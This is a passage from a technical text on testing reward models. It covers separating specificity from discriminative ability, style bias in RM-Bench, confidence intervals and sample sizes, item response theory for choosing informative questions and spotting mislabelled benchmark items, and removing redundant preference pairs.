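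Suppose a reward model scores the right answers red, green and violet at 3.0, 2.6 and 1.1, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, brown, at 0.4. It meets the accuracy condition, since 1.1 is above 0.4. It fails on margin because violet is only 0.7 above brown, while the right answers differ by up to 1.9. Training with these scores would do more to make the policy say "red" instead of "violet" than to stop it from saying "brown".

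Viswanathan and colleagues propose measuring the two abilities separately. Let r be the reward model's score, u the true quality of an answer, and ε a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie. Then

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b) )

Discriminative ability is a property of a reward model, unlike discrimination, which is a property of a test question. A tester needs to measure both specificity and discriminative ability, since a model that gives every answer the same score has perfect specificity but no discriminative ability.

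In one example, the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Two correct answers are Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

The team then applied the measures to the Ties subset, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores on each prompt.

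| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Ties accuracy | Ties margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

All four models separate right from wrong answers well, but they treat more than half of the supposedly equal pairs as different. The specificity figures may be somewhat too low, because the calculation also assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally bad. It therefore penalizes a reward model for scoring a nearly correct answer above an absurd one.

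The choice of tolerance also matters, because a larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. In a simplified model, the noise is uniform and its range equals the gap between neighbouring levels of quality. If the tolerance is a fraction ε of that gap, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). With no tolerance, the reward model has perfect discriminative ability and zero specificity. With a tolerance of half the gap, the figures are 87.5% and 75%. A tester should therefore fix ε before comparing models, or report both measures for several values of ε.

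There is some evidence that low specificity harms training. Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model from preference data in which 80% of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words, such as "possibly", in equally correct answers. The policy improved at the task at first, but then filled its answers with hedges and got worse. Grouping similar scores before training reduced the problem. With four existing reward models, this grouping improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made it significantly worse in none. All these experiments used one starting policy and one training algorithm.

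### The same content in different styles

*RM-Bench* tests whether a reward model can ignore length and formatting. It has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for mathematics and 228 for code. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, right and wrong, so the reward model cannot choose correctly just by recognising the stronger author. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect solution.

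GPT-4o then rewrote each answer, producing three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the chosen answer with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
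| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In an Easy comparison, the better answer is also longer or more richly formatted. In a Normal comparison the two answers match in style, and in a Hard comparison the worse answer is the longer or more richly formatted one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, got 89.0% of the Easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the Normal ones and only 46.6% of the Hard ones. It could often identify the better content when the styles matched, but it could also prefer a worse answer because of its style.

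A model can score well on the Hard comparisons because it favours short, plain answers, even if it judges content poorly. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model, scored 69.4% on Hard and only 57.5% on Easy, which suggests this bias. A model unaffected by style should score about the same on all three levels, so a tester should look at the differences between levels as well as the average.

The average can hide a large difference, as it does on the Safety section of RewardBench. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce its style bias. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy, while the overall score barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%.

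The strength of the style test varies by subject. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489, while in code the averages are 503 and 658. Shortening can also remove content, including the error that makes an answer wrong. The label on that pair then no longer holds, so a tester who copies this design should check the rewritten answers as well as the originals.

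### How precise a score is

A test score is an estimate, because another equally good set of questions would have produced a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points with 100 questions and 0.9 points with 1,865. The interval for the short test runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

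The overall score on RewardBench 2 is less precise than a score on 1,865 equally weighted questions would be, because it is a simple average of six subset scores. Each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 Focus prompts. If accuracy were 80% in every subset, the standard error of the average would be 1.1 points, the same as for about 1,290 equally weighted questions. The subset scores are much less precise. The top model's 66.3% on the 160 instruction-following questions has a standard error of 3.7 points, which matters when setting a pass mark for that skill.

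The usual interval is also generally too narrow for short tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, an interval meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval.

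### Comparing two reward models on the same questions

To rank two models, the tester needs the difference between their scores. If both models answer the same questions, the tester can measure this difference more precisely than either score. Only questions that exactly one model answers correctly affect the difference. If these make up a share d of the n questions, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(d / n).

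Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions, and model A is right on 60 of these and model B on 40. A leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point, so the lead is just significant at the usual 5% level. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been 1.8 points and the same lead would not have been significant. The table gives the standard errors for other test sizes, assuming accuracies near 80% and disagreement on 10% of the questions.

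| Questions | One score | Difference, separate questions | Difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,865 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

With a standard error of 1 point, a tester can't reliably detect a true difference of 2 points, because the observed difference will fall below 2 points about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, the tester needs about 7.85 × d / δ² questions. With 10% disagreement (d = 0.1), a difference of 5 points requires roughly 310 questions, 3 points requires 870, and 1 point requires 7,850. In a similar example, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a difference of 3 points, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

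*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes reporting this as the number of questions in a test divided by the number required. For 100 random questions and a target of 3 points, the ratio is 0.11. In the example above, the 900 questions on which the two models agreed did not help rank them, so a short test can do better if the tester knows in advance where models are likely to disagree.

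Without earlier results, a tester has to guess the rate of disagreement. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score. At 80% accuracy, this corresponds to disagreement on 16% of the questions. The result may not carry over to scalar reward models. Much of the noise in that study came from language models giving different answers to the same question, while a scalar model ordinarily gives the same text the same score. Generative reward models vary between runs, and averaging several verdicts per question reduces this noise.

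Harder questions don't reliably make up for having fewer of them. As Wang points out, a problem that almost every model fails usually provides no information, and each answer is still scored only as right or wrong.

### Repeated questions and shared errors

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. The nine comparisons that RM-Bench makes from one prompt are not, since a reward model that misses a factual error in one version of an answer will often miss it in the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

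design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise. RM-Bench has 1,327 groups of nine pairs, or 11,943 pairs in total. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 5, and the pairs would be as precise as about 2,400 independent ones. That number would be about 4,600 if ρ were 0.2, and 1,327 if all nine results in each group always agreed.

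Miller's measurements show that such losses can be large. The multilingual mathematics test MGSM contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and its true standard error was 1.88 times what the simple formula gave. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much information as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the simple formula gave about a third of the true standard error, and the 9,622 questions were equivalent to only about 1,030 independent ones.

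The correlation in RM-Bench is probably uneven. A style bias helps a reward model on the Easy comparisons and hurts it on the Hard ones, so the results for a single prompt can move in opposite directions. Ranking two models also depends on the correlation between the differences in their results, which may not equal the correlation between one model's results. A tester can avoid guessing these correlations by resampling the data. The tester draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all nine comparisons for each, recalculates the difference between the models, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the recalculated differences is the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for questions with several paraphrases, and *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered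 comparisons.

When one language model supplies all the labels or grades all the trained policies, adding questions does not remove its systematic errors. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 judgments by language models that graded answers on a scale. Reliability was defined as the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between the systems under test. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, two judges reached a reliability of 0.75 with 30 questions, while a single judge needed 77. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

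When the judges compared two answers directly, this limit almost disappeared, but systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. Anyone who uses a language model to label preference pairs should therefore show it each pair in both orders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring the choice of judge and prompt made standard errors 53 to 70% too small in two applications.

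### When a reward model makes no mistakes

Someone certifying a reward model may see it pass every question in a category. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making such a result surprising. With a failure rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n random questions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

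f = 3 / n

If a reward model answers n questions without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 questions. A single failure in 50 raises the limit to about 9%. With no failures in 50, the Wilson interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives an upper limit of 7%, because it allows for error in both directions. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a reward model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts takes about 300 questions without a failure, and showing that it fails on fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

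The rule holds only if the questions are independent and drawn at random from the prompts and answers the reward model will score in use. Ten scenarios in five wordings each may provide little more information than ten questions, and ten questions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. If the tester chose the questions because earlier reward models disagreed on them, the result does not reliably indicate the failure rate in ordinary use. A test shortened for ranking therefore needs a separate random sample before it can be used to certify a reward model.

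Random samples matter less for finding faults, since one reproducible failure is enough to show that a fault exists. They can also be a slow way to find a rare fault. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a tester needs 59 random questions if it affects 5% of prompts, and about 3,000 if it affects one prompt in a thousand. A tester who suspects a particular fault, such as a preference for answers that confidently state the wrong dose of a medicine, may find it with ten questions written to test for it.

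## Finding the questions that separate good reward models from bad ones

A test of randomly drawn questions has to be long because most of them do not help rank the models. A tester who already has results for a set of reward models can search the response matrix for questions that separated the strong models from the weak ones, and build a shorter test from those. The matrix also helps to find mislabeled questions, which can otherwise look like difficult ones.

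### Comparing the top and bottom models

One simple measure of discrimination needs only counting. The tester ranks the reward models by total score and takes the top 27% and the bottom 27%. The index for a question is the top group's pass rate minus the bottom group's. *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies this index, an old tool of educational testing, to language-model benchmarks. With 40 reward models each group has ten members, and four invented questions might give these results:

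| Question | Right in the top ten | Right in the bottom ten | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | −0.4 |

Only question 2 helps much in ranking the reward models. Question 4 has a negative index, so the better reward models agree with its label less often than the worse ones do, and the label may well be wrong.

A similar measure is the correlation, across all 40 models, between a model's result on one question and its score on the rest of the test.

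Both measures depend heavily on which models took the test. If the tester replaced the 20 weakest models with strong ones, the index of a question that only weak models fail would drop to zero, even though the question had not changed. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, is meant to separate the test takers' ability from the questions' properties by estimating both together.

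### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The most common version gives each reward model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance that the reward model answers the question correctly is

P = sigmoid(a(θ − b))

This is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula for preference pairs, except that a reward model now competes with a question instead of one answer competing with another. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination determines how quickly the chance changes on either side of that point, as two questions with a difficulty of 0 show:

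| | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Question with a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Software estimates these values by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the ones and zeros in the response matrix most probable. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so the scale has to be fixed by convention, usually by giving the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model in the matrix.

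Fitted abilities usually rank models in much the same order as plain scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 between the two on a range of safety benchmarks. The fitted values for the questions are therefore more useful than the fitted abilities to someone designing a short test.

### How much one question reveals about ability

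Statisticians measure a question's usefulness by its information, which in this model is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. It shrinks towards zero when success or failure is nearly certain. The table applies the formula to a reward model of average ability (θ = 0).

| Question | a | b | Chance of success | Information |
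|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched difficulty, high discrimination | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Matched difficulty, low discrimination | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Fairly easy, high discrimination | 2 | −1 | 88% | 0.42 |
| Very easy, high discrimination | 2 | −3 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| Very easy, low discrimination | 0.5 | −3 | 82% | 0.04 |

When difficulty matches ability, the question with a = 2 gives 16 times as much information as the one with a = 0.5. Information adds up across independent questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires a total of 25, which takes 25 questions with a = 2 or 400 with a = 0.5.

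High discrimination helps little when a question is much too easy or too hard for the model. The very easy question with a = 2 gives even less information than the very easy one with a = 0.5. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found the same pattern in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The most informative questions had a difficulty close to the model's ability, and far from that point discrimination had only a modest effect. A whole benchmark can also lack information. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that total information was low and flat for HellaSwag and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because their questions were so similar in difficulty and discrimination.

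In the formula, a weak model's chance of success can fall to zero. But a reward model that guesses on a preference pair is right half the time, so a correct result is weaker evidence of ability. A three-parameter version of the formula adds a floor for guessing. When a question's difficulty matches the model's ability, a 50% floor reduces the information it provides to a third of what it would be without a floor, and a 25% floor, as in questions with one good answer and three bad ones, reduces it to 60%.

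To rank the leading candidates, a tester should choose questions that these models get right about half to three-quarters of the time, depending on the floor. To find out whether a model reaches a given ability, the tester should choose questions that are most informative at that ability. The formula doesn't help find faults, because it assigns almost no information to a question that every reward model fails, such as the earlier one about a child's dose of a painkiller.

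### Questions that every model answers alike

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a model of this kind to results from 114 models on 20,986 questions. Six of the models were dedicated reward models. The other 108 were generative models prompted to pick the best answer, and they ranged from a small open model with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial ones. Land and Bikel left out models whose results closely matched another's. The questions came from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, three factual multiple-choice tests, and JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs on hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

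Before fitting, they dropped 137 questions for which the most common verdict was a tie or invalid, and 1,685 questions (8%) to which every generative model gave the same answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Same answer from every generative model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,652 | 523 | 20% |
| RM-Bench | 10,324 | 1,091 | 11% |
| JudgeBench | 249 | 5 | 2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,385 | 12 | 1% |
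| GSM8K, multiple choice | 1,317 | 21 | 2% |
| MATH, multiple choice | 4,894 | 33 | 1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 0 | 0% |

These constant questions cannot help rank the 108 generative models. They are most common among RewardBench's safety questions, where they make up almost a third (185 of 583). The count covers only generative models, so some of these questions may still separate other reward models. The easy safety questions also remain useful for certification.

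Every generative model was right on nearly all the constant questions, but on 27 of them, every one disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel read all 27 and found 22 wrong labels and five questions without a clear best answer, so none was a hard question with a correct label. In one, the user asks how to make escargot. The chosen answer is a one-sentence summary, and the rejected one is a full recipe with measurements and a baking time. Fifteen of the 27 come from the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, which set a shortened good answer against a longer or more richly formatted bad one.

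### Telling a wrong label from a hard question

Some models usually choose the answer that a wrong label marks as correct, so the pass rate alone is not enough to reveal the error. In the following invented example, a tester has sorted the models into four groups by ability. The two questions each have four possible answers and have the same average pass rate.

| Question | Weakest group | Second group | Third group | Strongest group | Average |
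|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a correct label | 25% | 30% | 45% | 80% | 45% |
| Wrong label | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 45% |

The difference lies in the trend. Stronger models become more likely to match a correct label and less likely to match a wrong one. Land and Bikel measure this trend with a four-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a(θ − b))

The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model does. For an ordinary question, even a very hard one, d is close to 1. The procedure has four steps.

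1. They estimate the models' abilities from 16,300 questions on which results agree reasonably well with the rest of the subset (a correlation above 0.2). This keeps wrong labels from distorting the abilities.
2. Holding the abilities fixed, they fit a curve to each question with the ceiling forced to 1, so that the chance of matching the label has to rise with ability.
3. They fit a second curve with the ceiling forced to 0, so that the chance has to fall with ability.
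4. They subtract the first curve's average log-likelihood, a measure of how well a curve predicts the results, from the second curve's. A positive difference means that the falling curve fits better and the label is suspect.

For the wrong label in the invented example, the falling curve has an average log-likelihood of about −0.53. The best rising curve is a flat line at 45%, which gives −0.69, so the difference is about +0.16. For the hard question with the correct label, the difference is about −0.10.

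The software's estimates of the ceiling give little basis for deciding which questions to review first, although looking for low values would be simpler. Most of the estimates are at one extreme or the other (12,357 are above 0.999 and 151 below 0.001). The search can also settle on a poor solution. For example, it gave one mislabelled question in RewardBench 2 a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve fitted the results better.

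### How well the method finds bad labels

The difference was positive for 874 of the 19,164 questions that Land and Bikel fitted, or 5%. Because 20,000 questions were too many for people to review, they used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to check these flags. It read strong models' arguments for and against each label, then classified the label as correct, wrong or subjective, meaning that either answer could reasonably win. By this standard, 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

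These figures also imply that the method probably misses around four in ten bad questions. About 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged questions are bad, which is roughly 550, while the flagged list contains about 700.

Simpler methods find wrong labels nearly as well as the full method at the top of the list. When the questions were sorted by their correlation with the rest of the subset, lowest first, 98% of the first 100 had wrong labels, the same as with the full method, and 88% of the first 200 did. Sorting by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label gave 89% for the first 100 and 91.5% for the first 200. A team that can review only 100 questions therefore loses little by using the correlation alone, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

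The main weakness of these results is that the reference verdicts came from a language model, GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the fit left the results almost unchanged, but the other strong models may share its biases, so the flags and verdicts could agree even where both are wrong. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious questions themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes defended a label when the question was subjective.

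Some flags are false alarms. The method flagged six of the 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that experts wrote and checked. Land and Bikel attribute this to weak models guessing while stronger ones settle on the same tempting wrong answer. A wrong label produces the same pattern in the response matrix, so they recommend using the flags only as a list for review. In a test of reward models, deleting flagged questions automatically could remove questions that expose real faults in the models. If strong reward models prefer a well-written answer with a dangerous error more often than weak ones do, the method will flag the question even though its label is right.

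*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) searched nine benchmarks for questions with statistics outside the range expected of a valid question. Experts reviewed the flagged questions and found up to 84% of them faulty.

### Where bad labels come from

Land and Bikel trace most of the errors in their list to three sources.

Benchmark builders often label answers by a mechanical rule that only approximates quality. For some RewardBench pairs, the rule was to choose the answer that GPT-4 scored higher. One of these pairs is about business etiquette in Japan. The chosen answer is a long list that includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, the reverse of the actual custom. The rejected answer is short and accurate.

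Some errors in test sets are copied from older benchmarks. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but when the builders of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, turned the problem into a multiple-choice question with ten options, their answer key listed 198.7 metres. JudgeBench copied the key, so it labels 198.7 as correct and 202.7 as wrong, although both are wrong.

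Some questions have no single best answer. For example, one RM-Bench prompt asks for a Rust function that returns the length of a string. The chosen and rejected answers contain the same function and differ only in the text around it.

The share of suspect labels varies widely between and within benchmarks. The method flagged 4% of the fitted questions in RewardBench, 7% in RM-Bench, 9% in JudgeBench and 10% in RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 has far fewer constant questions than RewardBench but a larger share of suspect labels. Its rate is highest (21%) for precise instruction following, the subset on which the benchmark's top reward model had its lowest score. In RM-Bench, the rate is 32% for hard chat pairs but about 8% for all hard pairs, so bad labels can explain only a small part of the low scores on hard pairs.

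### Check the labels before removing easy questions

Shortening a test by removing easy questions concentrates the wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 preference pairs have wrong labels, and a tester keeps the 100 pairs on which reward models most often disagree with the label. If 40 of the mislabelled pairs are among them, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 40%. A flawless reward model would then score 60%, and a model that had learned to agree with the errors would score higher. Land and Bikel found one leading reward model that agrees with suspect labels far more often than its peers do.

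Selecting questions by information does not exclude those on which stronger models do worse, because the formula squares the discrimination, a. A question with a = −2 therefore appears just as useful as one with a = 2. Some software forbids negative values, so a mislabelled question gets a discrimination near zero. It then looks like any other uninformative question, and the tester may discard it without noticing that its label needed correcting.

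A tester should therefore sort the questions by their correlation with the rest of their category and read those with negative values. After correcting or removing bad questions, the tester can estimate discrimination again and choose questions for the short test. The tester should separately read the questions that every model fails, because their correlation is undefined. If such a question is labeled correctly, it belongs in a collection for finding faults.

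The models used to check labels do not have to be reward models, since whether a label is right does not depend on which model takes the test. A team with few reward models can use strong chatbots. Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with fewer models, always keeping a wide range of ability. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious questions, again excluding subjective ones.

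| Models in the fit | Forced-ceiling method | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

The more elaborate method has no real advantage with 15 models or fewer. The last row has only seven models, so its second column is just the number of them that disagree with the label.

### Other ways to estimate discrimination

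A response matrix of ones and zeros omits which wrong answer a model chose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEval*, use this extra detail. In their model, each possible answer to a question has a plausibility score, and the chance that a language model picks an answer is proportional to e raised to that score. A language model is in one of two states for each question, which they call "known" and "unknown". In the "known" state the correct answer gets a bonus, d, and this bonus is the question's discrimination. (It has nothing to do with the ceiling in the four-parameter model.)

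Suppose a question has four equally plausible answers. A model in the "unknown" state picks the correct one 25% of the time. With d = 2, a model in the "known" state picks it 71% of the time, because e² / (e² + 3) = 0.71. With d = 0, both states give 25%, and with d = −1, the "known" state lowers the chance to 11%. The probability that a model is in the "known" state depends on how well its abilities (there can be up to ten) match those the question requires.

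The researchers fitted this to results from 213 language models, none of them reward models, on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted each benchmark's questions into five groups by discrimination. Rankings from the highest group had an average Spearman correlation of 0.90 with rankings from the full benchmark, while rankings from the lowest group could correlate negatively with the full rankings. Three of the benchmarks contained many questions with negative discrimination. The researchers suspect that the cause is random answers and shortcuts that happen to favour weaker models, but given what Land and Bikel found, some of these questions may have wrong labels.

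*MetaEval* also tests short versions of the benchmarks. The researchers grouped questions with similar values, kept one from each group, and used the fitted model to predict the full score. With about 300 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, the average error was 1.2 percentage points. A short test can therefore reproduce a long test's scores, but it also keeps the long test's faults. The method should suit questions with one good answer and three bad ones, where different reward models can score different bad answers highest. It adds less for preference pairs, which have only one wrong answer.

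Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, return to the ordinary formula with ability, difficulty and discrimination, but require that discrimination never be negative. Questions that do not separate the models can then get a discrimination of exactly zero, and a tester can remove them. The method also works on large tables. With 2,211 language models and up to 12,032 questions, it ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the quickest alternative, while a standard package produced no results on four of the six large benchmarks.

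They simulated benchmarks in which 5 to 50% of the questions had no discrimination, to test how reliably a zero identifies a useless question. None of the methods set a useful question to zero, but all of them left some useless questions above zero. A tester can therefore remove the questions set to zero with some confidence, but some of those left may also be useless.

### Too few reward models

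The values these methods assign to a question also depend on which models are in the fit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a widely used knowledge test on which college mathematics had some of the lowest discrimination and high-school politics some of the highest. Those results come from one set of language models, and other models could reverse them. The published work includes few reward models, with six in Land and Bikel's audit and none in *MetaEval*. A pair that every chatbot gets right can still separate scalar reward models if some of them are strongly biased toward long answers.

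Different kinds of judges can find different cases hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight human raters with 17 language models on 1,600 news summaries. People and language models agreed moderately on quality, with a rank correlation of 0.37. The researchers then measured difficulty by how far ratings strayed from what the summary's quality and the rater's strictness would predict. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models was only 0.089. Random noise in the ratings probably explains part of the gap, and rating summaries is a different task from ranking answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that difficulty carries over from chatbots to reward models.

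The number of reward models tested matters because each model adds only one result per question. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, adding models improved the estimates for questions, while adding questions mainly improved the estimates for models. With ten reward models, the correlation between the total score and a question that doesn't separate good models from bad ones has a standard error of about 0.33, so it will be above 0.33 or below −0.33 roughly a third of the time by chance. A tester who has ten models and keeps the questions with the highest correlations will therefore mostly select questions that scored high by chance. With 100 models the standard error falls to 0.10. Collecting results from that many models is feasible, since Malik and colleagues scored more than 100 for RewardBench 2.

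Even with more models, the fitted values can be unstable. A question's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. If the question has almost no discrimination, that point can lie far outside the range of real models, and a few changed results can move it a long way. Estimates of information can also depend heavily on how uncertainty is handled. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared information calculated from a single best estimate with information averaged over the plausible values. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.28 for models at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th, so the two methods can select different questions. Averaging is safer because a single estimate can give a question almost no information when its difficulty is just uncertain.

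### More than one kind of ability

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the standard formula, with a single ability scale, also implies that a more able model has a better chance on every question. Reward models do not behave this way. Land and Bikel estimated a separate ability for each model on each subset. The six reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on the factual mathematics tests. These differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability, which is modest but could easily change the order of two close candidates.

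A good question can discriminate poorly when reward models specialise. Among the leading reward models on the benchmark RMB, those that ranked higher for helpfulness tended to rank lower for harmlessness. If most of a test measures helpfulness, the models with the highest overall ability will tend to do worse on its harmlessness questions, so those questions will get low or negative discrimination even when their labels are correct. Keeping only the questions with the highest discrimination would remove much of the harmlessness section, and the shorter test would favour the models that are weakest on harmlessness.

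More flexible models can represent such patterns. *MetaEval* allows several abilities, and *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* places every model and question in a shared space, where a greater distance between a model and a question lowers the chance of success. But both methods estimate more values from the same table, which is hard with few reward models. A simpler remedy is to fix the number of questions per category in advance and calculate discrimination separately within each category.

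## Removing questions whose answers follow from other questions

Two questions can each separate good reward models from bad ones and still be redundant, like the Python and Java versions of the same bug in the invented table earlier. A tester can drop a question without looking at past results if its answer follows logically from the answers to others. This idea comes from robotics. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider, Anca Dragan and Scott Niekum looked for the shortest test that shows whether an agent, such as a robot, acts in line with a person's values. They compare it to a driver's test, which has to use a few tasks to assess any candidate.

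### The shortest test with the right verdict

Brown and colleagues call an agent aligned, to within a tolerance ε, if its behaviour never earns more than ε less than the best possible behaviour, measured by the person's own reward. From a pool of possible questions, the tester wants the smallest set T for which

P(agent passes T, given that it is not aligned) ≤ α

P(agent fails T, given that it is aligned) ≤ β

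α is the allowed rate of false passes, and β is the allowed rate of false failures. In the strictest version, ε, α and β are all zero, so the test must pass every aligned agent and fail every other one. This is a certification problem, and the definition does not depend on how many questions a failing agent gets right, so a test that meets it may be useless for ranking agents.

To find such tests, Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

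r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The features φ are numbers that describe an outcome, such as a car's speed and its distance from the middle of the lane, and the weights w are how much each one matters. The person and the agent use the same features and can differ only in their weights.

A reward model with weights w scores the chosen answer in a preference pair higher exactly when w · d > 0, where d = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected) is the pair's difference vector. The weights are a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the points where w · d = 0 form a plane through the origin. The pair's half-space constraint requires the weights to lie on the side of this plane where w · d > 0. Together, the constraints from all the pairs enclose a flat-sided cone that contains the aligned rewards.

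A question is redundant if every set of weights that satisfies the other questions' constraints also satisfies its own. That happens when its difference vector is a sum of other difference vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number. A model that gets those other pairs right has a positive score gap on each, so its gap on the redundant pair must be positive too.

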